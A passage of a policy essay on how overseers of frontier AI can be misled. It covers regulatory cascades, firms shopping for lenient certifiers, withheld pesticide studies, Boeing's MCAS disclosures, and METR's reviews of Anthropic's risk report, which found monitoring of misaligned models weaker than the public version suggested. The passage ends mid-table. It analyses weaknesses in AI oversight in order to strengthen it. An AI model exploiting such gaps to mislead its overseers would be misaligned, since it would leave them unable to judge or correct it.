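Laboratory experiments suggest that people follow others less than the theory predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had participants guess which of two urns was in use. Each participant privately drew one ball and then announced a guess to the others. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which the earlier guesses made copying rational. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first few draws were misleading.

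*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. When participants would have earned more by following others and ignoring their own signal, they earned only 53% of what they could have, hardly better than choosing at random. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, while a rational player would do so at any odds above even.

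If overseers demanded twice the usual odds before overriding their own bad result, the third overseer in line would need 75% confidence to do so, and would refuse at 70%. A cascade would then need three approvals in a row to start. The chance that an unsafe model begins with enough misleading results to start one would fall from 9% to 2.7%.

In most of these experiments the private signal was free, while an overseer has to spend resources on its own examination. In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged participants a small fee for a signal. Many later participants bought one, although in theory only the first should have. This is encouraging, but nobody could stop them from buying. Caillaud and Tirole's institute also wants to look, but it approves without reading the file because the developer has not provided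 it.

### What drug regulators do

Drug regulators are a better comparison for AI overseers because they have staff, legal duties and a long history of watching each other. In some notable cases, they have refused to follow each other. Thalidomide was already on sale in West Germany and Britain when its American distributor applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data, and the drug was still unapproved when evidence of severe birth defects emerged in 1961. In June 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Six months later, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing it, and a Japanese committee asked for more data.

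These regulators each received their own application file, so the cases are weak evidence of how an overseer responds when it sees only another overseer's verdict. Frequent agreement doesn't prove copying either, because good evidence should lead two competent reviewers to the same answer. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) found that the two agencies, which both reviewed the evidence, agreed on more than nine in ten applications. When they disagreed, they had usually judged the drug's effectiveness differently or received different clinical data.

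Many regulators openly rely on foreign approvals. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs that certain foreign regulators have approved, with a target of 60 days in the simplest cases. It asks for the foreign regulator's assessment reports and can still refuse approval. The World Health Organization's *Good Reliance Practices* (2021) encourages this, but says a regulator that relies on another's work remains responsible for its own decision. Such schemes generally require the product to be the same one the first regulator assessed.

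An assessment report is much more informative than a verdict alone because it shows the later regulator which tests the first one relied on and where it had doubts. But it is the first regulator's account, and it can't reveal a trial that the company never submitted. Reliance on this scale shows that regulators are willing to save effort by trusting each other, but not how many would have decided differently after a full review. Measuring the harm from rubber-stamping would require that number.

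### Whether Tesla's European approvals are a real case

A current case in car regulation looks much closer to a persuasion cascade. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the driver watches. It does not meet existing EU rules, so Tesla needs an exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lets one country's authority grant a provisional approval valid only in that country, which other countries may accept. Under the regulation's chapter on *New Technologies or New Concepts*, the first authority must promptly send the others a file that includes test descriptions and results. An exemption for the whole EU needs the Commission's authorisation, after a vote by the member states.

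The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It had examined the system for more than 18 months, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data.

Tesla used the Dutch approval to seek others. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that four days later, a Tesla manager was lobbying Swedish officials to approve the system before regulators there had reviewed any documentation. Tesla also asked Estonia and Finland to recognise the Dutch decision. The Next Web (2026) reported at the time that the company expected Germany, France and Italy to do so. RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it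 extensively."

By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without testing anything themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). By October, seven countries had followed the Dutch, and regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote, according to a Reuters investigation in Claims Journal, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

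A regulator that accepts another's certificate without running new tests may still have examined the evidence. Electrek's *Tesla 'FSD' approved in Denmark, 4th European country in 2 months* reports that Denmark's road authority said it had thoroughly reviewed the technical documentation and agreed with the Dutch assessment. Electrek concluded that each country was essentially rubber-stamping the Dutch review. Both accounts may be partly right, since a regulator can read a file carefully and still have no way to find a weakness that the first examiner's tests missed.

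Most of the file's contents are secret. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW refused to publish its test results, citing Tesla's commercial secrets, but was sharing some testing information with other European regulators. Norway's authority said it had reviewed Dutch data and found that it differed from the statistics on Tesla's website, which made the cars look safer. So at least some later regulators saw more than RDW's decision, and one of them used the data to correct Tesla's claims.

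The sceptical countries also did not simply follow the earlier approval. In June, Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still reviewing the documentation and examining icy roads, overtaking on bends and a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The same month, a Swedish authority recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla made changes, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). In July, France's transport minister said the country would not approve the system in its current form.

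Tesla then changed the product. Germany backed EU approval in October after agreeing with Tesla that the system could exceed the speed limit by at most 10% (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). RDW approved the lower limit in November (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Italy's endorsement that month brought the number of member states in favour to 12 of 27 (David Prior, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, 2026). Approval needs 15, representing 65% of the EU's population. France now plans to vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). The vote could take place on 15 December (European Transport Safety Council, *Q&A*, 2026).

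Tesla's campaign therefore fits half of Caillaud and Tirole's description. The company deliberately used one approval to win others, and the law encouraged this because one overseer had to approve first. The other half, in which later overseers approve because they cannot see the evidence, is much less certain. The best evidence for it is that the early followers accepted a version whose speed setting allowed 50%, which Germany and others later found unacceptable. But Denmark raised concerns about speeding before approving, so it probably knew about the problem and judged it tolerable.

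The case also shows how a weakness in the first examination can affect later overseers' decisions. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla repeatedly tried, with some success, to make the Dutch review less intensive and to set the terms of the tests. RDW denies that this affected its independence. If overseers who relied on the approval believed the review was more demanding than it was, they gave the approval too much weight, and reading a summary of the review might not have corrected them.

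Under European car law, later approvals depend on the first one, so they are at least easy to undo. If the EU refuses the exemption, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the Danish one ends with it, according to Electrek. The law also obliges the first authority to send the others its test results. The laws and agreements on frontier AI contain no comparable duty between overseers, so an AI developer trying the same approach would find it easier to show later overseers only the first one's verdict, without the test results behind it.

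## Learning from industries where firms choose their overseer

Bond issuers, banks, device makers and drug companies have long been able to choose who examines them, so there is evidence on whom they choose and how those overseers respond. Picking the most lenient overseer available is often a mistake for the firm.

### Who wants a friendly certifier

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study a firm that must convince users to adopt its product. The firm picks a certifier, which examines the product and gives a verdict, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care more about the firm's interests than others. A tough certifier approves less often, but users are more willing to adopt what it approves.

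Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) restate the model simply in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. The product's value to users is a + b + c, where a is the strength everyone can see, b is quality that only the certifier discovers, and c is any concession the firm makes, such as free licences. The certifier endorses the product if a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the firm's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives it. Users know α and adopt an endorsed product if they expect a + b + c to be at least zero.

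Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10, and the firm makes no concessions. A product with a visible strength of −2 needs an endorsement, because without one users expect it to be worse than nothing. A certifier that cares only about users would endorse it when hidden quality is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. A certifier friendlier to the firm might endorse it when hidden quality is at least −6, which happens 80% of the time. Hidden quality then averages 2 among endorsed products, just enough to offset the visible weakness, so users still adopt. If the certifier were any friendlier, users would ignore its endorsement.

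A product with a visible strength of −4 needs a tougher certifier. Hidden quality must now average 4 among endorsed products, so the cut-off has to be −2, and the firm succeeds only 60% of the time. If the firm makes a concession that gives users one extra point of value, it can use a certifier with a cut-off of −4 and succeed 70% of the time. The concession is worthwhile if it costs less than a seventh of the firm's profit. For an AI developer, the concession might be stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

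Firms with well-regarded products therefore choose friendly certifiers, while firms with doubtful products need tough ones. The reasoning is the same as for Caillaud and Tirole's informational pivot, with users in place of the second overseer. So a developer's choice of a lenient auditor is poor evidence that its model is bad, because the developer may have a good enough reputation to manage without a strict one.

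Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the firm's own choice when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the product is attractive. These results don't carry over easily to AI safety because they concern the firm and its users, but an unsafe AI model can also harm people who never chose to use it.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to the firms that sponsor technologies, using signs such as an all-corporate membership. Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53. Bodies that required free licences had an average score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Friendlier bodies also tended to handle more mature technologies, as the model predicts. The scores are crude,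 and two of the three researchers were testing their own theory.

The pattern was weaker in fields with few standards bodies. Chiao and colleagues explain that where firms have little choice, a friendly certifier may have to demand large concessions before anyone believes its endorsement. Frontier AI has few examiners, so demanding rules would not prove that an examiner is tough.

### When a firm can try again after a refusal

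In the basic model, the firm gets one attempt. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) let the firm try another certifier after a refusal. If the first certifier keeps refusals secret, the firm may do best to start with a demanding certifier and try an easier one only if refused.

Buyers should then think less of the easier certificate. Suppose half of all products are high quality and half of the sellers try the demanding certifier first. Of every 100 products, 25 high-quality ones pass the demanding certifier, and 25 low-quality ones fail and go to the easier one. The other 50 go straight to the easier certifier, and half of those are high quality. So only 25 of the 75 products with the easier certificate, or one in three, are high quality.

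Certifiers have a commercial reason to keep refusals quiet, because sellers dislike the stigma. Farhi and colleagues describe this practice at credit rating agencies. A company that disliked its proposed rating could appeal, and if the appeal failed, it could pay a "break-up fee" and the agency might never publish the rating. Agencies also sold advice on how they would rate a hypothetical deal, so a client could learn the likely outcome before deciding whether to ask for a rating.

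In this model, requiring certifiers to reveal refusals may not help buyers. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), a later version of the model, finds that compulsory disclosure benefits sellers and has mixed effects on buyers, who end up knowing less about quality. This is probably because fewer sellers risk applying to the demanding certifier when a refusal will be made public.

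### Shopping and catering in credit ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model a bond issuer that collects several ratings and publishes the best. Each agency is honest, but its ratings contain errors. If two agencies' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one notch on the rating scale, the higher rating will be about 0.56 notches too high on average. If the standard deviation is two notches, it will be about 1.13 notches too high. Publishing only the best rating should therefore inflate ratings most for products that are hard to assess.

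An agency may also relax its own standards to win or keep a client, which economists call catering. Anyone designing a disclosure regime needs to know whether firms are shopping or agencies are catering, because a list of refusals would expose shopping but not catering, which produces no refusals.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the bundles of loans and bonds that did great damage in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Issuers cut each bundle into slices, and the safest slices got the top rating, AAA. The sample covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA slices worth $1.8 trillion.

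If issuers were only shopping for ratings, a CDO with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one with a single rating, whose issuer might have tried and failed to get the second. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted yields about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs with both ratings. Even a 0.04-point reduction was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer on an average deal, three times the typical fee for a rating.

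The investors were wrong, since CDOs with only one of the two ratings had 63% to 72% lower odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions in the deal's prospectus. Deals rated only by S&P also had about half the odds of a later downgrade. For deals rated only by Moody's, the difference in downgrades disappeared once the researchers allowed for yields at issue. Only about 11% of deals had a single rating, and issuers may have sold the deals with two ratings to less sophisticated investors.

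The best evidence of catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues could reconstruct the assumptions of both Moody's and S&P. The agencies nearly always agreed on the AAA rating, but their estimates of default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. They closed the gap with adjustments outside their models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying loans were more generous by the same amount, Moody's adjusted upward by 3.5%.

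The CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the agencies weren't adjusting their figures for a good reason, such as information that their models left out. When S&P had originally thought the underlying loans riskier than Moody's did, it also downgraded the deal further than Moody's did. The two agencies seem to have returned to their original views.

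Selective disclosure played a part too. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the investment bank talked to both and could choose which preliminary results to pass on. Eric Kolchinsky, a former team managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The bank found another agency and still got the two AAA ratings it wanted.

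This evidence complicates the case for sharing information among overseers. If a firm pays its overseers and can replace them, telling each one what the others are about to decide may push them all toward the most lenient standard. Sharing test results is probably safer than sharing draft verdicts.

Other researchers found more support for shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had failed to get a second. It also notes that more than 80% of slices had two or three ratings, which limits how much shopping could explain. Griffin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to timing, since the earlier study's data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. That study also examined the securities inside the CDOs, not the CDOs' own slices.

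Ordinary corporate bonds provide clearer evidence of shopping. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how favourably each agency viewed a given firm relative to the other agencies. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the firm, especially when they had only one rating, and the effects were strongest for complex bonds. Issuers also often delayed the less favourable ratings until after the bond was sold. This sequencing is almost the same as in the two-overseer example, with the sale in place of the lenient overseer's final decision.

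Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default, but Kronlund found that investors had allowed for the bias. The issuers therefore gained less than they would have from naive buyers. They may still have gained something if some buyers were subject to rules based on the official rating.

The rest of the corporate bond evidence, which Griffin and colleagues review, is mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that competition from a third agency, Fitch, lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings, but found no evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. Xia (2012) found that S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Competition among overseers may therefore help or harm, depending on whose business they compete for.

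### How much the choice of bank supervisor matters

American banks choose among public supervisors by choosing a charter. Rosen (2005) explains that a nationally chartered bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A state-chartered bank answers to its state and to a federal body, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation if it doesn't.

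Different banks choose different supervisors, so ordinary data can't easily show whether one supervisor is more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state banks that federal and state supervisors are legally required to take turns examining at fixed intervals. The bank cannot choose whose turn it is, and both supervisors apply the same rules. Federal supervisors still downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading banks more often.

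Banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in the industry, as the cause of the leniency. They attributed it to the states' greater concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and funding. An AI overseer could be lenient for the same reasons, even if no one had tried to influence it.

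State supervisors objected to some of the data and to the involvement of the Federal Reserve, which employed two of the four researchers when the first version appeared. The supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers a formal response. The researchers' link to one side of the comparison is a fair concern, but it doesn't explain why leniency predicted later trouble.

The rotation study measures how supervisors differ, while *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examines what a bank gains by changing supervisor. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a bank might switch just as its condition was improving. Rezende therefore used the fees that chartering authorities charge. A bank that switches to save on fees has a reason unrelated to its soundness, so any rise in its rating probably comes from the switch.

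Ratings did improve after a switch, by a large amount, whether the bank moved to a national or a state charter. If one group of supervisors were simply softer, only moves towards it should have helped. The finding suggests that supervisors treat new arrivals favourably, perhaps to attract or keep them. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so the new ratings probably overstated their health. (US law has restricted charter changes by troubled banks since 2010, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) gives the procedures.)

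### Sending overseers a product that should fail

Studies of ratings and charters rely on statistics to work out whether the overseers or the firms differed. An undercover test largely avoids this problem because the investigator knows exactly what each overseer saw and what the right answer was.

In the United States, an ethics board must approve many medical studies on people, and companies can hire a commercial board to do it. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, invented a company, a medical device and a badly flawed trial, and sent the trial plan to three commercial boards. Kutz (2009) presented the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Two boards refused, with comments that included "awful" and "a piece of junk", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The third,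 Coast, thought the device "probably pretty safe" and approved the trial unanimously.

A real company could have sent its plan to all three boards and mentioned only Coast. Each extra submission would raise its chance of at least one favourable result, as hidden repeats of a test do.

Three boards are too few to estimate how common such approvals were. Data presented at the hearing showed that Coast had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years, though boards often ask for changes instead of refusing, and most of the proposals may have been sound. Coast's chief executive told Congress that the sting was illegal and that no real client had defrauded the board, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). Coast later conceded that it saw weaknesses in the system. Within weeks it had agreed to stop reviewing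 new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration and was closing down, as Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*.

The GAO also invented an ethics board, and the federal health department accepted the fake board's paperwork. Any regime that accepts an approval from a "qualified" auditor without checking the auditor's qualifications could make the same mistake.

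In 2012, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and the Daily Telegraph tested Europe's system for certifying medical devices. Device makers need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products, and one certificate allows sales across the EU. The reporters invented a metal hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The implant's file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, a detail also reported in Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices*.

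Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and its fee depended partly on whether the product passed. Two bodies in Turkey offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The reporters also went to an office block in Seoul in search of a certificate, according to Cohen's (2012) *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*.

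No notified body gave the hip a final certificate. A spokesman for SGS, one of the companies involved, said the full technical review would have found the fault. He may be right. The reporters were also looking for weak notified bodies, so their results don't show how a typical one behaved. But a company shopping for a certificate would look for weak bodies too, and would need to find only one.

### Innocent reasons for choosing an overseer

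A firm may choose an overseer for its speed or expertise and get a lenient one by accident. Since the financial crisis, most American banks that changed charter have been small ones moving from national to state supervision, according to the Richmond Fed. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth explained that a state regulator is more likely than a federal one to answer a small bank's phone call. These banks may be no weaker than others, and a supervisor that deals with many small banks may understand them better.

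An AI developer might similarly choose an auditor that knows its type of model, can handle secret material or can start next week. Speed is an ambiguous reason, though. Farhi and colleagues consider certifiers that attract sellers by working faster but less accurately, and a developer could honestly want the speed while also benefiting from the faults the auditor misses.

Later outcomes are the best way to tell these explanations apart. If firms chose overseers only for speed or expertise, those that switched should do as well afterwards as others with the same verdict. But the banks that switched in Rezende's study failed more often, and the corporate bonds with flattering ratings defaulted more often. The undercover tests for ethics boards and medical devices include no such follow-up, so they show that weak overseers existed but not how many real companies sought them out.

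### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Firms gained the most from shopping around for an overseer where they chose the overseer, paid it, could hide its refusals and needed only one approval. The table compares these conditions across industries.

| Overseer | Does the firm choose it? | Does the firm pay it? | Can refusals stay hidden? | Is one approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies before the crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, though investors paid more for two |
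| US bank supervisors | Yes, through its charter | Yes, in fees | Partly: ratings are confidential | Yes, one charter |
| European device certifiers in 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for early enquiries | Yes |
| US commercial ethics boards in 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| AI auditors under the White House agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes, no published rule prevents it | Yes, for the pledge |
| British and American AI testing institutes | It can decline to take part | No | Partly: publication is patchy | It needs no approval to release |
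| EU AI Office and US state offices | Only by staying out of the market | No fee it could take elsewhere | Not from the overseer itself | No |

All four conditions hold for the auditors. The published commitments don't require a company to name the auditors it approached and turned down, and there are no verdicts to study yet.

Catering may be a bigger danger than shopping here, because an auditor that specialises in frontier AI will have very few possible clients and could lose much of its business by upsetting one. Griffin and colleagues cite work by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that larger issuers of mortgage-backed securities got more favourable ratings and that their deals later did worse. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would have less to lose, but it might know less about AI.

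The testing institutes need access to developers' models, though they don't depend on developers' money. A developer that can withhold its next model therefore has some of the influence of a paying client. There is no sign that the British institute has softened a report to keep its access, and its critical findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents suggest it has not.

A developer cannot replace the EU AI Office or the state offices while it stays in their markets, so it is hard to shop for an overseer in the usual way. The banking evidence suggests that these offices could still differ in strictness. The New York and California laws are so similar that researchers may eventually be able to compare how the two states treat the same incidents by the same companies.

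The last condition is weaker for AI than for devices or clinical trials, because a developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval. A favourable audit would be worth much more if a law or a large buyer required one.

A flattering verdict does less harm when its readers can discount it. Investors could discount inflated ratings on corporate bonds but not on CDOs, which were newer and harder to understand. AI models are also new and hard to understand, and AI auditors have no long record of verdicts to compare with later outcomes. Serious public AI incidents are also much rarer than bond downgrades, so it could take years to discover that one auditor was more lenient than the rest.

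## Checking whether overseers were told different things

Overseers can compare their files to find out, before any disaster, whether a developer gave them different evidence. The best worked example comes from pesticides, where two researchers found missing studies mostly by reading public documents.

### Missing pesticide studies

Pesticide makers commission most of the animal tests that regulators use to judge their products. One kind, the developmental neurotoxicity test, looks for damage to the growing brain. A laboratory gives the pesticide to pregnant and nursing rats, then examines the brains and behaviour of their young. The EU does not require this test for every pesticide, but a company that has done one must include it in its approval dossier or justify leaving it out.

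*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reported that a company-sponsored test of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2001 found changes in the activity of young rats. The test was missing from the glyphosate dossier that EU authorities were then considering. A follow-up paper, *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023), checked how often this happened.

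They started with studies that companies had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which they found in four collections and a few other sources. They counted only full-scale studies that followed an official test guideline, which excluded pilot studies and academic work. The pesticide had to have an agricultural use, and its EU summary dossier had to be publicly available. If a laboratory had repeated a study at about the same time, they counted the two as one. This left 35 studies.

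The most recent EU dossiers contained 26 of the 35 studies. The other nine (26%) were missing, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for any omission. For each missing study, they searched later assessment reports and minutes of expert meetings to see whether the authorities had obtained it another way. They also asked the Swedish regulator about the four pesticides that were on sale in Sweden when the studies were finished, and found that no company had told it about the results.

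Three of the nine studies affected regulators' decisions once the regulators received them. Studies of the insecticide abamectin that Syngenta sponsored in 2005 and 2007 led the EU to lower its safe exposure limits, and some uses, such as on apples, may have to stop. A study of ethoprophos contributed to the EU's refusal to renew its approval in 2019, and one of pymetrozine contributed to a stricter hazard classification. Four more studies could change a limit or classification, although Mie and Rudén deliberately used a low threshold for judging this. One study made no difference, and Mie and Rudén knew too little about the last to judge its effect.

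Bayer and Syngenta, which had each sponsored three of the missing studies, responded that they had met the EU's requirements at the time. Mie and Rudén disagree, because EU rules called for a "full and unbiased report of the studies conducted" throughout the period. But Mie said in Stockholm University's *Companies withhold studies of potential harm from pesticides*, "We do not know how the producers have reasoned in these cases."

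Some omissions may have been accidental. Syngenta was not among the five companies that applied to renew abamectin's approval, so the applicants may not have had Syngenta's studies. AMVAC asked the EU not to require a brain study of fenamiphos, although one already existed. That study was almost entirely reassuring, so AMVAC gained little by leaving it out.

Authorities may have already seen a study that is missing from a company's latest dossier. AMVAC's dossier on ethoprophos summarised seven older studies of reproduction and development but left out the one in which the EPA had found effects at every dose. EU reviewers had assessed that study in 2005 and reported no behavioural effects.

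Mie and Rudén did not compare the results of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 submitted ones, which would give more evidence of the companies' motives. If the submitted studies were just as worrying as the missing ones, the companies were probably not choosing which studies to submit based on their results.

European authorities had found four of the missing studies themselves and learned of the other five from Mie and Rudén. By spring 2023, the European Food Safety Authority had requested one of those five, on buprofezin, and planned to consider it in the pesticide's review. The EU's chemicals agency confirmed the effects in the glyphosate study but set them aside, partly because it could not rule out that impurities had caused them. Mie and Rudén think the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in November 2023.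 Mie and Rudén knew of no company that had faced a penalty for withholding such a study.

Comparing regulators' lists of studies can also miss a problem when every regulator has the study. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, obtained the raw data from a test of the insecticide chlorpyrifos that both American and European authorities held. The laboratory had concluded that low and middle doses did not affect the brain, but at those doses the cerebellum, a part of the brain, was 8% to 11% smaller relative to brain weight than in untreated rats.

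### Two accounts of the same aircraft software

The officials who had different information about the Boeing 737 MAX worked for the same agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, while a separate Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed. Both groups had to consider MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

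Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about this change. Other Boeing employees had told FAA airworthiness staff about it. The training group removed MCAS from its final report in 2017, so US airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it. MCAS later played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

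The FAA's airworthiness staff did not all have the same information. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, while key certification engineers said they did not know this. An international panel had found in 2019 that the certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete system.

Boeing had a motive for keeping the training requirement low. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. But in 2022 a jury acquitted the only person charged, one of the two technical pilots. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers did not keep him informed. It can be hard to tell deception from poor communication, even with access to a company's private messages.

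To find the problem, both groups would have had to compare what Boeing had told each of them about when MCAS acts, and when Boeing had told them. Comparing lists of topics would not have been enough, because both groups had heard of MCAS. AI overseers could miss a similar problem if two of them, or two teams in one office, know that a model has a safeguard but have different accounts of when it operates.

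### What METR saw that the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of unequal disclosure in frontier AI, because METR could compare private material with what the company published. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July and was published in redacted form on 14 August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An overseer with only the public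 report might reach the same verdict but rely too much on the monitoring, and so be too slow to change its mind as the models became more capable.

The second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public report as saying that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

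The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more private evidence. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised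 by a figure of 1.3 or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

Some of what the private data added is still visible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Including scores from unreleased models makes that argument much harder to sustain and raises the estimated speed-up on benchmarks from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence probably changed its view considerably.

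These redactions don't look like an attempt to win a favourable verdict. Anthropic gave METR the evidence, and METR was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion and to report where redactions mattered. The commercial reason is also believable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors. But outsiders can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, much of which METR said was open to several interpretations. It is unclear whether the EU AI Office or the government testing institutes received the private version.

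METR's access was also incomplete, because it neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. A testing institute, by contrast, might use a model for weeks and never see the company's training data. When two overseers compare files, each may find that it is missing something.

### How AI overseers could compare their files

The pesticide method needs some changes for AI, because an AI test's title reveals much less about how it was run. Two overseers who want to compare files could each fill in a short record for every test they have seen, and only then exchange the records. They would leave out the results, so they could often compare files even when the results are secret. This won't always work, since METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

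The overseers should agree in advance which tests count, as Mie and Rudén did. But they should list every run separately, since a developer that hides repeats can make a weak result look strong. They will also have to design the form themselves, because AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could verify (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

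| What to compare | Innocent reason for a mismatch | Pattern that suggests selection |
|---|---|---|
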